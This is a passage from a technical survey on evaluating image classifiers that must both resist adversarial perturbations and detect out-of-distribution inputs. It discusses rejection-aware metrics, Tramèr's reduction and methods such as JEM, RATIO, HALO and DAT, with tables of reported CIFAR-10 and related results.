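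Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, take a third position, that a system should reject the images it would mislabel, whether or not someone has altered them. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks label more than half of all attacked images correctly, so rejecting every altered image would discard many correct labels. But a network's confidence doesn't reliably show which labels are correct. One such network labelled 53.6% of attacked images correctly, and a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of the correctly labelled images raised accuracy on the accepted ones only to 57.2%. A threshold on the probability the network gave the correct class would have raised it to 88.8%, but a deployed system doesn't know the correct class.

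The disagreement changes what an attack has to achieve. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted label and $y$ for the correct one, and let $\delta$ be any change within the budget. If rejecting an altered image counts as a success, the system fails on $x$ when

$$\hat y(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; S(x)<\tau, \quad\text{or some } \delta \text{ gives }\; \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y \;\text{ and }\; S(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

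If rejection counts as an error, the system fails when

$$\text{some } \delta \text{ gives }\; \hat y(x+\delta)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; S(x+\delta)<\tau$$

The first condition still counts rejecting an unaltered image as a failure, because otherwise a system could get a perfect result by rejecting everything. *ATRO* (2020), which trains two-class classifiers with a rejection option, avoids this problem by giving every rejection a fixed penalty $c$. At $c=0$, the classifier can reject every input without penalty. At $c \ge \tfrac12$, rejecting is no better than guessing, because a random guess between two classes is wrong half the time.

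Under the second condition, an image fails if either of two things goes wrong, so the tester can run AutoAttack and the ID→OOD attack separately and count the images that survive both. In the example, this gives the 30 to 60 survivors. Under the first condition, an image fails only if both things go wrong in a single altered image, which the separate attacks don't test. If the system accepts and correctly labels all 100 unaltered images, and AutoAttack found every image whose label can change, then between 70 and 100 survive. The same system could therefore score as low as 30% or as high as 100%, depending on which condition is used and how much the two kinds of failure overlap.

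### Attacks that need a wrong label and acceptance

AutoAttack stops once the label changes, so the classifier often has low confidence in the new label. Suppose a detector rejects any image that the classifier labels with a confidence below 0.7. AutoAttack alters a cat image until the classifier labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.48, and the detector rejects it. If rejections count as correct, this image raises the robustness score. But a few more attack steps might have raised the probability of "dog" to 0.9, and the detector would then have accepted the wrong label. Plain AutoAttack therefore overstates robustness under this scoring rule.

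Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR uses a robust network and runs ten PGD steps within a small ball around each incoming image, with a radius of about 1.4 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. If this changes the label, the system rejects the image. An attacker must therefore find an image well inside the region of a wrong class. The attack designed for CPR tries every wrong class in turn and raises its probability for both the altered image and the version that the ten PGD steps produce.

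The table shows the percentage of images on which each system succeeds. Rejecting an altered image counts as a success. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network with CPR | Dataset | AutoAttack alone | Attack on label and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 60.7 | 57.4 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| Adversarial training | SVHN | 64.2 | 56.7 |
| TRADES | SVHN | 71.1 | 62.9 |

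Using AutoAttack alone overstates the result by 3 to 8 points. Chen and colleagues still keep it in their ensemble because it may succeed on some images that the other attacks miss.

When the detection score is the maximum softmax probability, the attacker only has to maximise the probability of a wrong class. Other scores need a combined objective. One option is to maximise the smaller of two margins: the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit, and the detection score minus its threshold. The attack succeeds when both margins are positive, though the tester may have to rescale them so that one doesn't dominate the search.

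An attack can have a suitable goal and still be weak. Stutz and colleagues attacked their network by maximising the probability of the wrong classes. When Chen and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10, the network succeeded on 43.7% of images. Their own attack, which maximises the log probability of each wrong class separately, lowered this to 27.7%. The logarithm may explain part of the difference, because the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so it is close to zero when the wrong class's probability starts near zero.

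### What follows from treating altered images as OOD

Lorenz and colleagues go further than counting rejection as a success. In their 2024 study of 16 post-hoc detectors, every altered ID image counts as OOD, and the AUROC measures how well a detector separates altered images from the originals. The attacks target only the classifier. Besides PGD, they include DeepFool, which looks for a small change that just crosses the nearest decision boundary. These are some of the AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network:

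| Detection score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| GEN | 0.418 | 0.860 | 0.002 | 0.630 |
| KNN | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |

PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so the classifier ends up assigning a wrong label with high confidence. On ImageNet, the softmax score therefore ranks altered images as more familiar than unaltered ones in about 96% of pairs. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the softmax score detects many more of its images. The Mahalanobis score detects PGD images almost perfectly on ImageNet but is no better than guessing on DeepFool images.

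Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors perform inadequately and that only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, offer partial protection. Even this overstates the protection, because none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and the Mahalanobis score failed completely when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it directly.

Under this convention, even a robust network can score poorly. If altering an image never changes a system's label or score, the altered images have exactly the same scores as the originals, so the AUROC in this test is 0.5, the same as for guessing. The same system's performance wouldn't drop under the ID→OOD attack described earlier. A detector that does well in this test gives altered ID images low scores, which is what an ID→OOD attacker wants.

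The test may also count correct decisions as errors. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that Lorenz and colleagues also used, succeeded on only 59.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the test included the failed attempts, a detector's score fell when it accepted images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

### Joint metrics for a classifier that may reject

Stutz and colleagues combine the label and the threshold in a single error rate. For $n$ ID images, with $c(x)$ as the maximum softmax probability, it is

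$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\; c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\right]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau\right]}$$

The error is the number of images with an accepted version that the classifier mislabels, divided by the number with any accepted version. If 90 of 100 images have an accepted version and 27 of those have one that is mislabelled, the error is 27/90, or 30%. An image is left out of both counts if the system rejects every version of it, so a high threshold could make the error look small. Stutz and colleagues limit this by requiring that 99% of the correctly labelled unaltered images pass. They don't report AUROC because it gives weight to thresholds that would reject far too many of these images.

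Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains the network to become less confident as the change to an image grows, until it gives every class the same probability at the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ ball used in training. The low confidence is meant to continue outside the ball and so protect against attacks the network hasn't seen. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 68.4% for the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training, slightly worse than the 62.7% of comparable adversarial training. For an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 2, which neither network had trained on, CCAT's error was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training.

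CCAT depends heavily on free rejection, however. Chen and colleagues define a metric between the two conventions, in which rejection is an error for small changes and acceptable for larger ones. For a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the system fails if

- some change of size up to $\alpha\varepsilon$ makes it reject the image, or
- some change of size up to $\varepsilon$ makes it accept a wrong label.

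This is the first failure condition above at $\alpha = 0$ and the second at $\alpha = 1$. The two parts need separate attacks, but the tester can combine the records as before. The next table gives the percentage of images that survive. The MNIST budget is 0.4, larger than the 0.3 used in training, and the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255.

| System | MNIST, $\alpha=0$ | MNIST, $\alpha=0.05$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.05$ |
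|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| CCAT | 75.5 | 0.6 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 90.4 | 90.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

On MNIST, CCAT looks far better than adversarial training if rejections aren't penalized. But a change of only 0.02 can make CCAT reject almost any test image. On CIFAR-10, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 limits changes to 0.4 brightness steps, less than an ordinary image file can store, and an attacker can still get every image rejected or mislabelled.

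CPR's result barely changes between these two values of $\alpha$, but at $\alpha=1$, at most 44.4% of the CIFAR-10 images survive. Adding CPR to the adversarially trained network therefore raises the result by 9 points if rejection is never counted as an error and lowers it by at least 3 points if rejection is always counted as one.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve over $\alpha$ so that users can apply the rejection loss that suits their application. If the loss for a rejection falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered image to 0 at the full budget, the expected loss is the average error along the curve. On CIFAR-10, the expected loss is 0.464 with CPR and 0.524 for the same network without rejection, so CPR is still worthwhile for that user.

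### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that letting a classifier reject altered images instead of labeling them correctly makes robustness easier only to a limited extent. Any system that succeeds on a certain share of images at distance $\varepsilon$, counting rejection of altered images as success, can be turned into a classifier without a rejection option that succeeds on at least the same share at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

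The new classifier handles an image $\hat x$ as follows:

1. It runs the original system. If the system accepts $\hat x$, it returns that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat x$, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the original system succeeds on an image $x$ with a budget of 8 brightness steps, and an attacker moves $x$ by up to 4 steps to $\hat x$. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the new classifier searches all images within 4 steps of $\hat x$ for an image the system accepts. It always finds one, because $x$ is within that range and the system accepts $x$. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from $x$. The system gives the correct label to every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier returns the correct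 label.

This classifier is impractical because a neural network may accept images anywhere in the ball, and no efficient search is sure to find one. The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a system that rejects any image with a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$ is equally robust at $\varepsilon$. CPR is a practical approximation of this system that uses a smaller radius and replaces the exhaustive search with PGD.

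Tramèr uses the reduction to check published claims. Many papers report only how often their detector misses altered images and how often it rejects unaltered ones. Adding these two rates to the ordinary error rate gives an upper limit on the share of failures. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 5% ordinary error, at most 19% missed attacks and at most 20% false alarms, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4. The implied success rate is at least $100 - 5 - 19 - 20 = 56\%$. By the reduction, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 56% would then exist at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. (An AUROC on its own can't be converted this way, because it doesn't give the two error rates at any particular threshold.)

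For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. Stronger attacks later broke several of them.

The reduction doesn't prove such claims false, since an impractically slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computation. Certified results also fit the predicted factor of two in perturbation size. The best certified classifier in the comparison reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

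The same check works with current figures. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so anyone who claims a higher success rate with rejection at 16/255 is also claiming a record for classification at 8/255. CPR passes easily, because its 56.7% at 8/255 implies only 56.7% for a classifier at 4/255, and the best classifier trained without extra data had already reached about 79% there when Tramèr wrote. The proof requires every accepted image to have a correct label, so it can't be used to check how a detector handles images from unfamiliar classes.

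## What studies found when one model took both tests

In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues trained a single network, JEM, that seemed to resist altered images and recognise unfamiliar ones. Both results looked much worse when other researchers used stronger attacks. Two later methods, RATIO and HALO, do better by training on attacked versions of both familiar images and outliers.

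### JEM

JEM (short for joint energy-based model) makes use of the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the class probabilities. It treats $e^{f_y(x)}$ as proportional to the probability density of image $x$ together with label $y$. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}, \qquad \log p(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \log Z$$

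The constant $Z$ is the same for every image, so the energy score at a temperature of 1 ranks images exactly by their density. Adding 10 to every logit therefore makes the density about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as high.

Cross-entropy doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so JEM's training adds a second term, $\log p(x)$. Training on this term raises the energy score of training images and lowers the score of images sampled from the network's own density. To get a sample, the training program starts from an earlier sample, or occasionally from random noise, and takes 20 noisy steps that raise the energy score.

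Grathwohl and colleagues expected JEM to be robust because its training, like adversarial training, follows a gradient to a new image and then corrects the network's response to it. They also tried to undo attacks by running sampling steps on each image before classifying it. The number in the names JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10 is the number of these steps. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, as originally reported and as Croce and Hein measured them with AutoAttack.

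| Network | 8/255, reported | 8/255, AutoAttack | 4/255, reported | 4/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8 | 6.36 | 50.8 | 42.55 |
| JEM-1 | 41.8 | 8.15 | 67.1 | 45.49 |
| JEM-10 | 47.6 | 9.92 | 72.6 | 47.97 |

At 8/255, ten sampling steps seemed to add 28 percentage points. Under AutoAttack they added less than four.

The original test was fairly thorough. Grathwohl and colleagues ran PGD with 40 iterations and 20 restarts, computed gradients through the sampling steps, and averaged over several runs to reduce the randomness. They also tried two attacks that don't use gradients. They attacked only 300 images, but the resulting standard error of about 3 points is far too small to explain a 38-point gap.

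Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 and then gave the same altered images to JEM-1 and JEM-10, without attacking the sampling steps. Grathwohl and colleagues had also tried this, but their images often stopped fooling the network after a few sampling steps. Their PGD attack searched for the smallest change that fooled the network, which probably left the images so close to the decision boundary that sampling could push them back across it. Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows. Croce and Hein's results for the individual attacks fit this explanation, because Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced JEM-10's accuracy to 11.69%, while FAB, which stays near the boundary, left it at 63.07%.

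JEM's detection results were mixed from the start. Grathwohl and colleagues tried three scores: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and a new one based on how steeply the energy score changes around an image. A real image should lie in a region where the density changes slowly, so the new score is the negative size of that gradient. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

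| OOD images | Ordinary network, maximum probability | JEM, maximum probability | JEM, energy score | JEM, gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Uniform noise | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The energy score, which the theory most directly supports, did worst on all three sets of photographs. The maximum probability did better on them, but in most pairs, it ranked random noise as more familiar than the real CIFAR-10 image.

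Augustin and colleagues retested JEM-0 using the maximum probability as the detection score and got an average AUROC of 0.750 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.942 for an ordinary network. Much of the difference comes from uniform noise, on which JEM's AUROC was 0.118. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.877 and 0.940. When they altered the OOD images within an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 to raise JEM's confidence, its average AUROC fell to 0.146. They didn't attack the other two scores.

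### RATIO

Augustin and colleagues' own method, RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution), attacks both kinds of image during training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_i} L\left(y,\, \hat p(x+\delta)\right)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_o} L\left(\tfrac{1}{K},\, \hat p(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

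Here $L$ is the cross-entropy between the desired probabilities and those the network gives. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, the attacker alters an outlier to make the network more confident, and training pushes the probability of every class back toward $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ reflects the expected frequency of outliers relative to familiar images.

Removing parts of this objective gives three earlier methods. Removing the second term gives adversarial training. Removing the first maximum, so that only outliers are attacked, gives ACET, and removing both maxima gives outlier exposure.

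Augustin and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, RATIO-0.25 with $\varepsilon_i = 0.25$ and RATIO-0.5 with $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$. Both used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, with $\varepsilon_o = 1$. The next table compares them with other networks. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives AUROC after an OOD→ID attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked, $\ell_2$ 1.0 |
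|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 15.0 | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 20.8 | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 34.2 | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 0.956 | 0.836 |

Under attack, the AUROC of outlier exposure falls close to zero, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 does slightly better than a detector that gives every image the same score. RATIO-0.25 matches the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, has higher clean accuracy, and is far better at detection with or without an attack.

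Robust accuracy is usually measured at an attack budget of 0.5, but attacked AUROC is measured at 1.0, and this difference affects which RATIO network looks better. Augustin and colleagues recommend RATIO-0.25 because it keeps more clean accuracy. When both tests use a budget of 1.0, though, RATIO-0.5 has 10 percentage points higher robust accuracy than RATIO-0.25, and its attacked AUROC is only 0.007 lower.

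The detection attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, was reasonably strong, but it altered only OOD images. The last column therefore doesn't measure attacks that make the detector reject in-distribution images.

Croce and Hein later measured a robust accuracy of 72.91% for RATIO-0.5, close to the 73.27% in the original paper. This correction is much smaller than JEM's, partly because Augustin and colleagues had already used a version of AutoAttack. They chose when to stop adversarial training based on PGD results for the test images, which may have made the robust accuracies slightly too high.

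### Why attacking outliers might also protect labels

ACET never attacks familiar images during training, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly under AutoAttack. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked outliers teaches the network to ignore features that shouldn't affect its confidence, and that this carries over to familiar images. RATIO also trains on more images than adversarial training does, which may reduce overfitting. Its robust accuracy was highest at the end of training, whereas with adversarial training it tends to peak earlier and then decline.

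Attacking familiar images during training seems to help detection in turn, since both RATIO networks have a higher attacked AUROC than ACET. This comparison is less clean because the ACET network was a ResNet-18, while the RATIO networks were larger ResNet-50s. Augustin and colleagues couldn't get ACET to work on the larger network, a problem they didn't have with RATIO. ACET's training attack was often too weak to find high-confidence outliers, and the network ended up giving even familiar images a confidence of about 0.1, which is close to uniform for ten classes.

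Training for low confidence on outliers also made the networks underconfident on familiar images. Before temperature scaling, RATIO-0.25 had a calibration error of 26.1% on a separate validation set. A temperature of 0.43 reduced this to 4.6%. Augustin and colleagues chose the temperature on that set before testing the networks, and say it had little effect on AUROC.

### RATIO's results by dataset

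The average AUROCs include two sets of artificial noise among the six OOD datasets. Results for the other four show more clearly what RATIO adds:

| OOD images | Ordinary, unaltered | Adversarial 0.5, unaltered | RATIO-0.25, unaltered | Adversarial 0.5, attacked | RATIO-0.25, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.620 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.853 | 0.916 | 0.485 | 0.730 |
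| LSUN classrooms | 0.956 | 0.907 | 0.983 | 0.528 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet without CIFAR-10 classes | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.511 | 0.735 |
| Average of these four | 0.939 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.536 | 0.792 |

On unaltered images, RATIO mainly recovers the detection performance lost through adversarial training. Against CIFAR-100, the hardest of the four sets for a network under attack, it exactly matches ordinary training. RATIO improves detection much more under attack, and does so for all four sets. Leaving out the noise lowers its average score under attack from 0.843 to 0.792.

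The training outliers came from the same collection as CIFAR-100, which could have made the CIFAR-100 test too easy. Results on unaltered images show little sign of this, because outlier exposure used the same outliers and scored only 0.914 against CIFAR-100, slightly below ordinary training.

RATIO's performance depends heavily on the in-distribution data. For a network that classifies house numbers, RATIO-0.25 had an AUROC of 0.999 on unaltered images and 0.975 under attack, with a robust accuracy of 64.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, its average AUROC under attack was 0.545, and the noise test set raised that average. Over the four photographic sets alone, the average was 0.405, below the 0.5 that a constant score would get.

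### ALOE and HALO

ALOE uses the same objective as RATIO, but with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared it with their own method, HALO, and several others on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. All the networks had the same basic architecture, and the methods that needed training outliers used the same set.

HALO builds on TRADES, which separates two goals that ordinary adversarial training combines. One part of the TRADES loss rewards a correct label on the unaltered image. The other penalises any difference between the probabilities for the unaltered and attacked versions, whether or not the label is correct. HALO applies the second part to outliers too:

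$$\ell_{\text{ID}} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\hat p(x), y\right) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat p(x), \hat p(x+\delta)\right) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\left(\hat p(x+2\delta), \tilde y\right)$$

$$\ell_{\text{OE}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat p(x), \mathcal U\right) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat p(x), \hat p(x+\delta)\right)$$

The total loss is the average of $\ell_{\text{ID}}$ over familiar images plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ over outliers. CE is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal U$ gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. For outliers, the first term equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of the network's probabilities, so reducing it spreads the probability more evenly across the classes.

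HALO's KL penalty is stricter than detection needs. Suppose an attack changes the predicted probabilities for an image from 90% cat to 90% dog, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The entropy is unchanged, so an entropy-based detector would give both versions of the image the same score, but HALO still penalises the change heavily.

The last term of $\ell_{\text{ID}}$ comes from HAT, the form of adversarial training mentioned earlier that loses less clean accuracy. Adversarial training can make a network resist changes well beyond the intended budget, which lowers accuracy. HAT doubles the attack's change $\delta$ and trains the network to give the resulting image, $x+2\delta$, the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary network gives to $x+\delta$. The robust network therefore learns to keep its label under changes within the budget, but not under much larger ones.

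In the experiment with points on a plane described earlier, only training with attacks on both familiar and outlier data made a network fully robust. The task was solvable, so the other networks failed because of their training. The two familiar classes were 3 × 3 squares, 3 units apart, and the outlier squares were farther away. The attacker could move a point by up to 1.5 units in each direction, so no two attacked regions overlapped.

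### HALO on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used GEN as the detection score, except for ATD, which has its own. It attacked familiar images, outliers, and both together with 40 PGD steps. These are some of the AUROCs on unaltered images and with both kinds attacked:

| OOD images | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, both | TRADES, unaltered | TRADES, both | ATD, unaltered | ATD, both | HALO, unaltered | HALO, both |
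|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.000 | 0.717 | 0.445 | 0.801 | 0.350 | 0.834 | 0.489 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.770 | 0.492 | 0.863 | 0.406 | 0.907 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.801 | 0.518 | 0.866 | 0.376 | 0.946 | 0.619 |
| Textures | 0.966 | 0.001 | 0.737 | 0.481 | 0.899 | 0.460 | 0.961 | 0.706 |
| Places365 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.492 | 0.855 | 0.388 | 0.897 | 0.550 |
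| MNIST | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.516 | 0.336 | 0.996 | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.771 |

On SVHN, outlier exposure detects unaltered images almost perfectly but fails completely under attack. TRADES, which trains without outliers, does much worse on unaltered images but scores slightly above 0.5 under attack. HALO does better than TRADES on both unaltered and attacked images for every dataset.

With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, HALO still does worse than a constant score, which has an AUROC of 0.5, when the attacker alters both the familiar images and the outliers. Its AUROC is 0.669 when the attacker alters only the familiar images and 0.675 when the attacker alters only the outliers. These one-sided attacks are probably more realistic.

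ALOE did worse than TRADES under two-sided attacks on five of the six datasets. Against SVHN, for instance, its AUROC was 0.351. Training on attacked outliers therefore doesn't guarantee robust detection, and the details of the loss matter. Those details may also matter for ATD, which beat every other method on the handwritten digits of MNIST but did worse than TRADES on the other five datasets. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training overfits to that simple dataset.

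ATD was originally tested with a feature extractor trained on extra data, but this comparison left out the extra data. In a second experiment, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATD and HALO for longer and with 500,000 additional images. ATD's two-sided AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.350 to 0.447, while HALO's rose only from 0.489 to 0.494. Some of HALO's lead in the table may therefore be due to ATD needing more data.

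### The same robust accuracy, different detection

HALO's ablation study, which added parts of the loss one at a time, gives the clearest evidence of how the two tests relate. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adjusted the settings so that all four networks had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack. Every attack used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The figures are means over three training runs. Accuracies are in percent, and AUROC is averaged over six OOD datasets.

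| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AUROC, unaltered | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.57 | 47.98 | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.608 | 0.463 |
| HAT | 83.64 | 47.62 | 0.763 | 0.582 | 0.626 | 0.437 |
| HALO without the helper term | 83.40 | 47.10 | 0.902 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.588 |
| HALO | 84.22 | 47.55 | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.604 |

The networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack differs by less than one percentage point, but their AUROC on unaltered images ranges from 0.719 to 0.920. TRADES has the highest robust accuracy but the lowest AUROC in three of the four detection columns. Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from training on outliers, and the helper term adds only about 0.02.

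Better detection on unaltered images also doesn't guarantee better detection on attacked ones. HAT has a higher AUROC than TRADES on unaltered images, but a lower one when the attacker alters both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

Adding a helper term for outliers made nearly everything worse. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 42.84% and the two-sided AUROC fell to 0.511. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that loosening the network's resistance just beyond the budget is harmful for outliers, because test outliers may look quite different from training outliers.

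The weights in the loss allow some trade-offs. A larger $\eta$, which gives outliers more influence, improved detection in every setting but slightly reduced clean and robust accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 improved AUROC under two-sided attacks but reduced it under either one-sided attack. Using separate values of $\beta$ for familiar images and outliers can improve detection under one direction of attack, but the gains were small. The best setting for ID→OOD attacks raised average AUROC from 0.776 to 0.780, and the best for OOD→ID attacks raised it from 0.801 to 0.807.

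HALO's label and detection attacks use the same norm and budget, so a tester could combine their results for each image, but the paper reports only separate averages for the two attacks.

### How strongly the detectors were attacked

HALO's labels were tested with standard AutoAttack, but its detection score was tested only with PGD from a single random start. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked whether more steps would strengthen the PGD attack. The two-sided AUROC averaged 0.631 with five steps and 0.618 with 40, and barely changed with 120. This suggests that 40 steps are enough for this attack, but another starting point or objective might still work better.

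HALO was also tested for gradient masking, this time with the maximum softmax probability as the score. Against CIFAR-100, its two-sided AUROC was 0.455 under its own PGD attack, 0.692 with altered images borrowed from ATD, and 0.686 under Square Attack adapted to detection. The gradient attack was the strongest, as one would expect from a network with useful gradients. However, Square Attack had only 1,000 queries, a fifth of what it gets in AutoAttack.

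Another weakness is that PGD didn't attack the detection score itself. It changed the average log probability over all classes, which is highest when the probabilities are uniform. A low average is meant to indicate a familiar image. But this average can disagree with the detector about which image looks more familiar, as in this three-class example:

| Probabilities | Average log probability | Maximum probability | GEN score |
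|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | −2.77 | 0.50 | −2.24 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −2.03 | 0.90 | −2.26 |

An OOD→ID attack would select the first row because it has the lower average. A detector based on the maximum probability would score the second row as far more in-distribution, so the attack could end up with the wrong image. GEN scores the first row as slightly more in-distribution, so the mismatch matters less in HALO's main results. An Auto-PGD attack on GEN itself would still be a better test.

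### HALO on other datasets

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, HALO keeps its advantage over TRADES on unaltered images but loses it when both familiar and unfamiliar images are attacked. In another ablation study, HALO's AUROC was 0.772 on unaltered images and 0.301 with both kinds attacked, compared with 0.695 and 0.300 for TRADES. The robust accuracies were again almost equal, at 22.78% for HALO and 22.80% for TRADES. These accuracies come from a reduced version of AutoAttack on 2,000 images, which gives results about one percentage point too high.

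The larger number of classes in CIFAR-100 doesn't seem to be the main reason for HALO's poor detection under attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it against CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 0.741 on unaltered images and 0.307 under two-sided attacks, compared with 0.682 and 0.241 when it was trained on all 100 classes. Using fewer classes helped a little, but detection under attack was still very poor.

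Tiny ImageNet was also difficult, even with the attack budget reduced to 2/255. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, HALO's AUROC was 0.609 on unaltered images and 0.337 when both the Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images were attacked.

HALO did much better on German traffic signs, with textures as the OOD images. At 8/255, its AUROC was 0.998 on unaltered images and 0.943 under two-sided attacks, while ATD had 0.979 and 0.810. Textures look nothing like traffic signs, so this is an easy detection task. The result shows that robust detection is possible in such cases, but a car's detector would also have to recognise when a sign is unfamiliar.

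### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, return to JEM's idea that one network can classify images and model their density. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), combines adversarial training for the labels with a more stable way to train the energy score. It starts from outliers and takes a fixed number of gradient steps that raise their energy scores. Training then raises the energy scores of real images and lowers those of the altered outliers:

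$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\log \sigma\left(S_{\text{energy}}(x)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{altered}}\left[\log\left(1-\sigma\left(S_{\text{energy}}(x)\right)\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. RATIO's attack on outliers looks similar, but RATIO keeps each altered outlier within a small ball. DAT sets no such limit, because it uses the same procedure after training to turn outliers into realistic new images.

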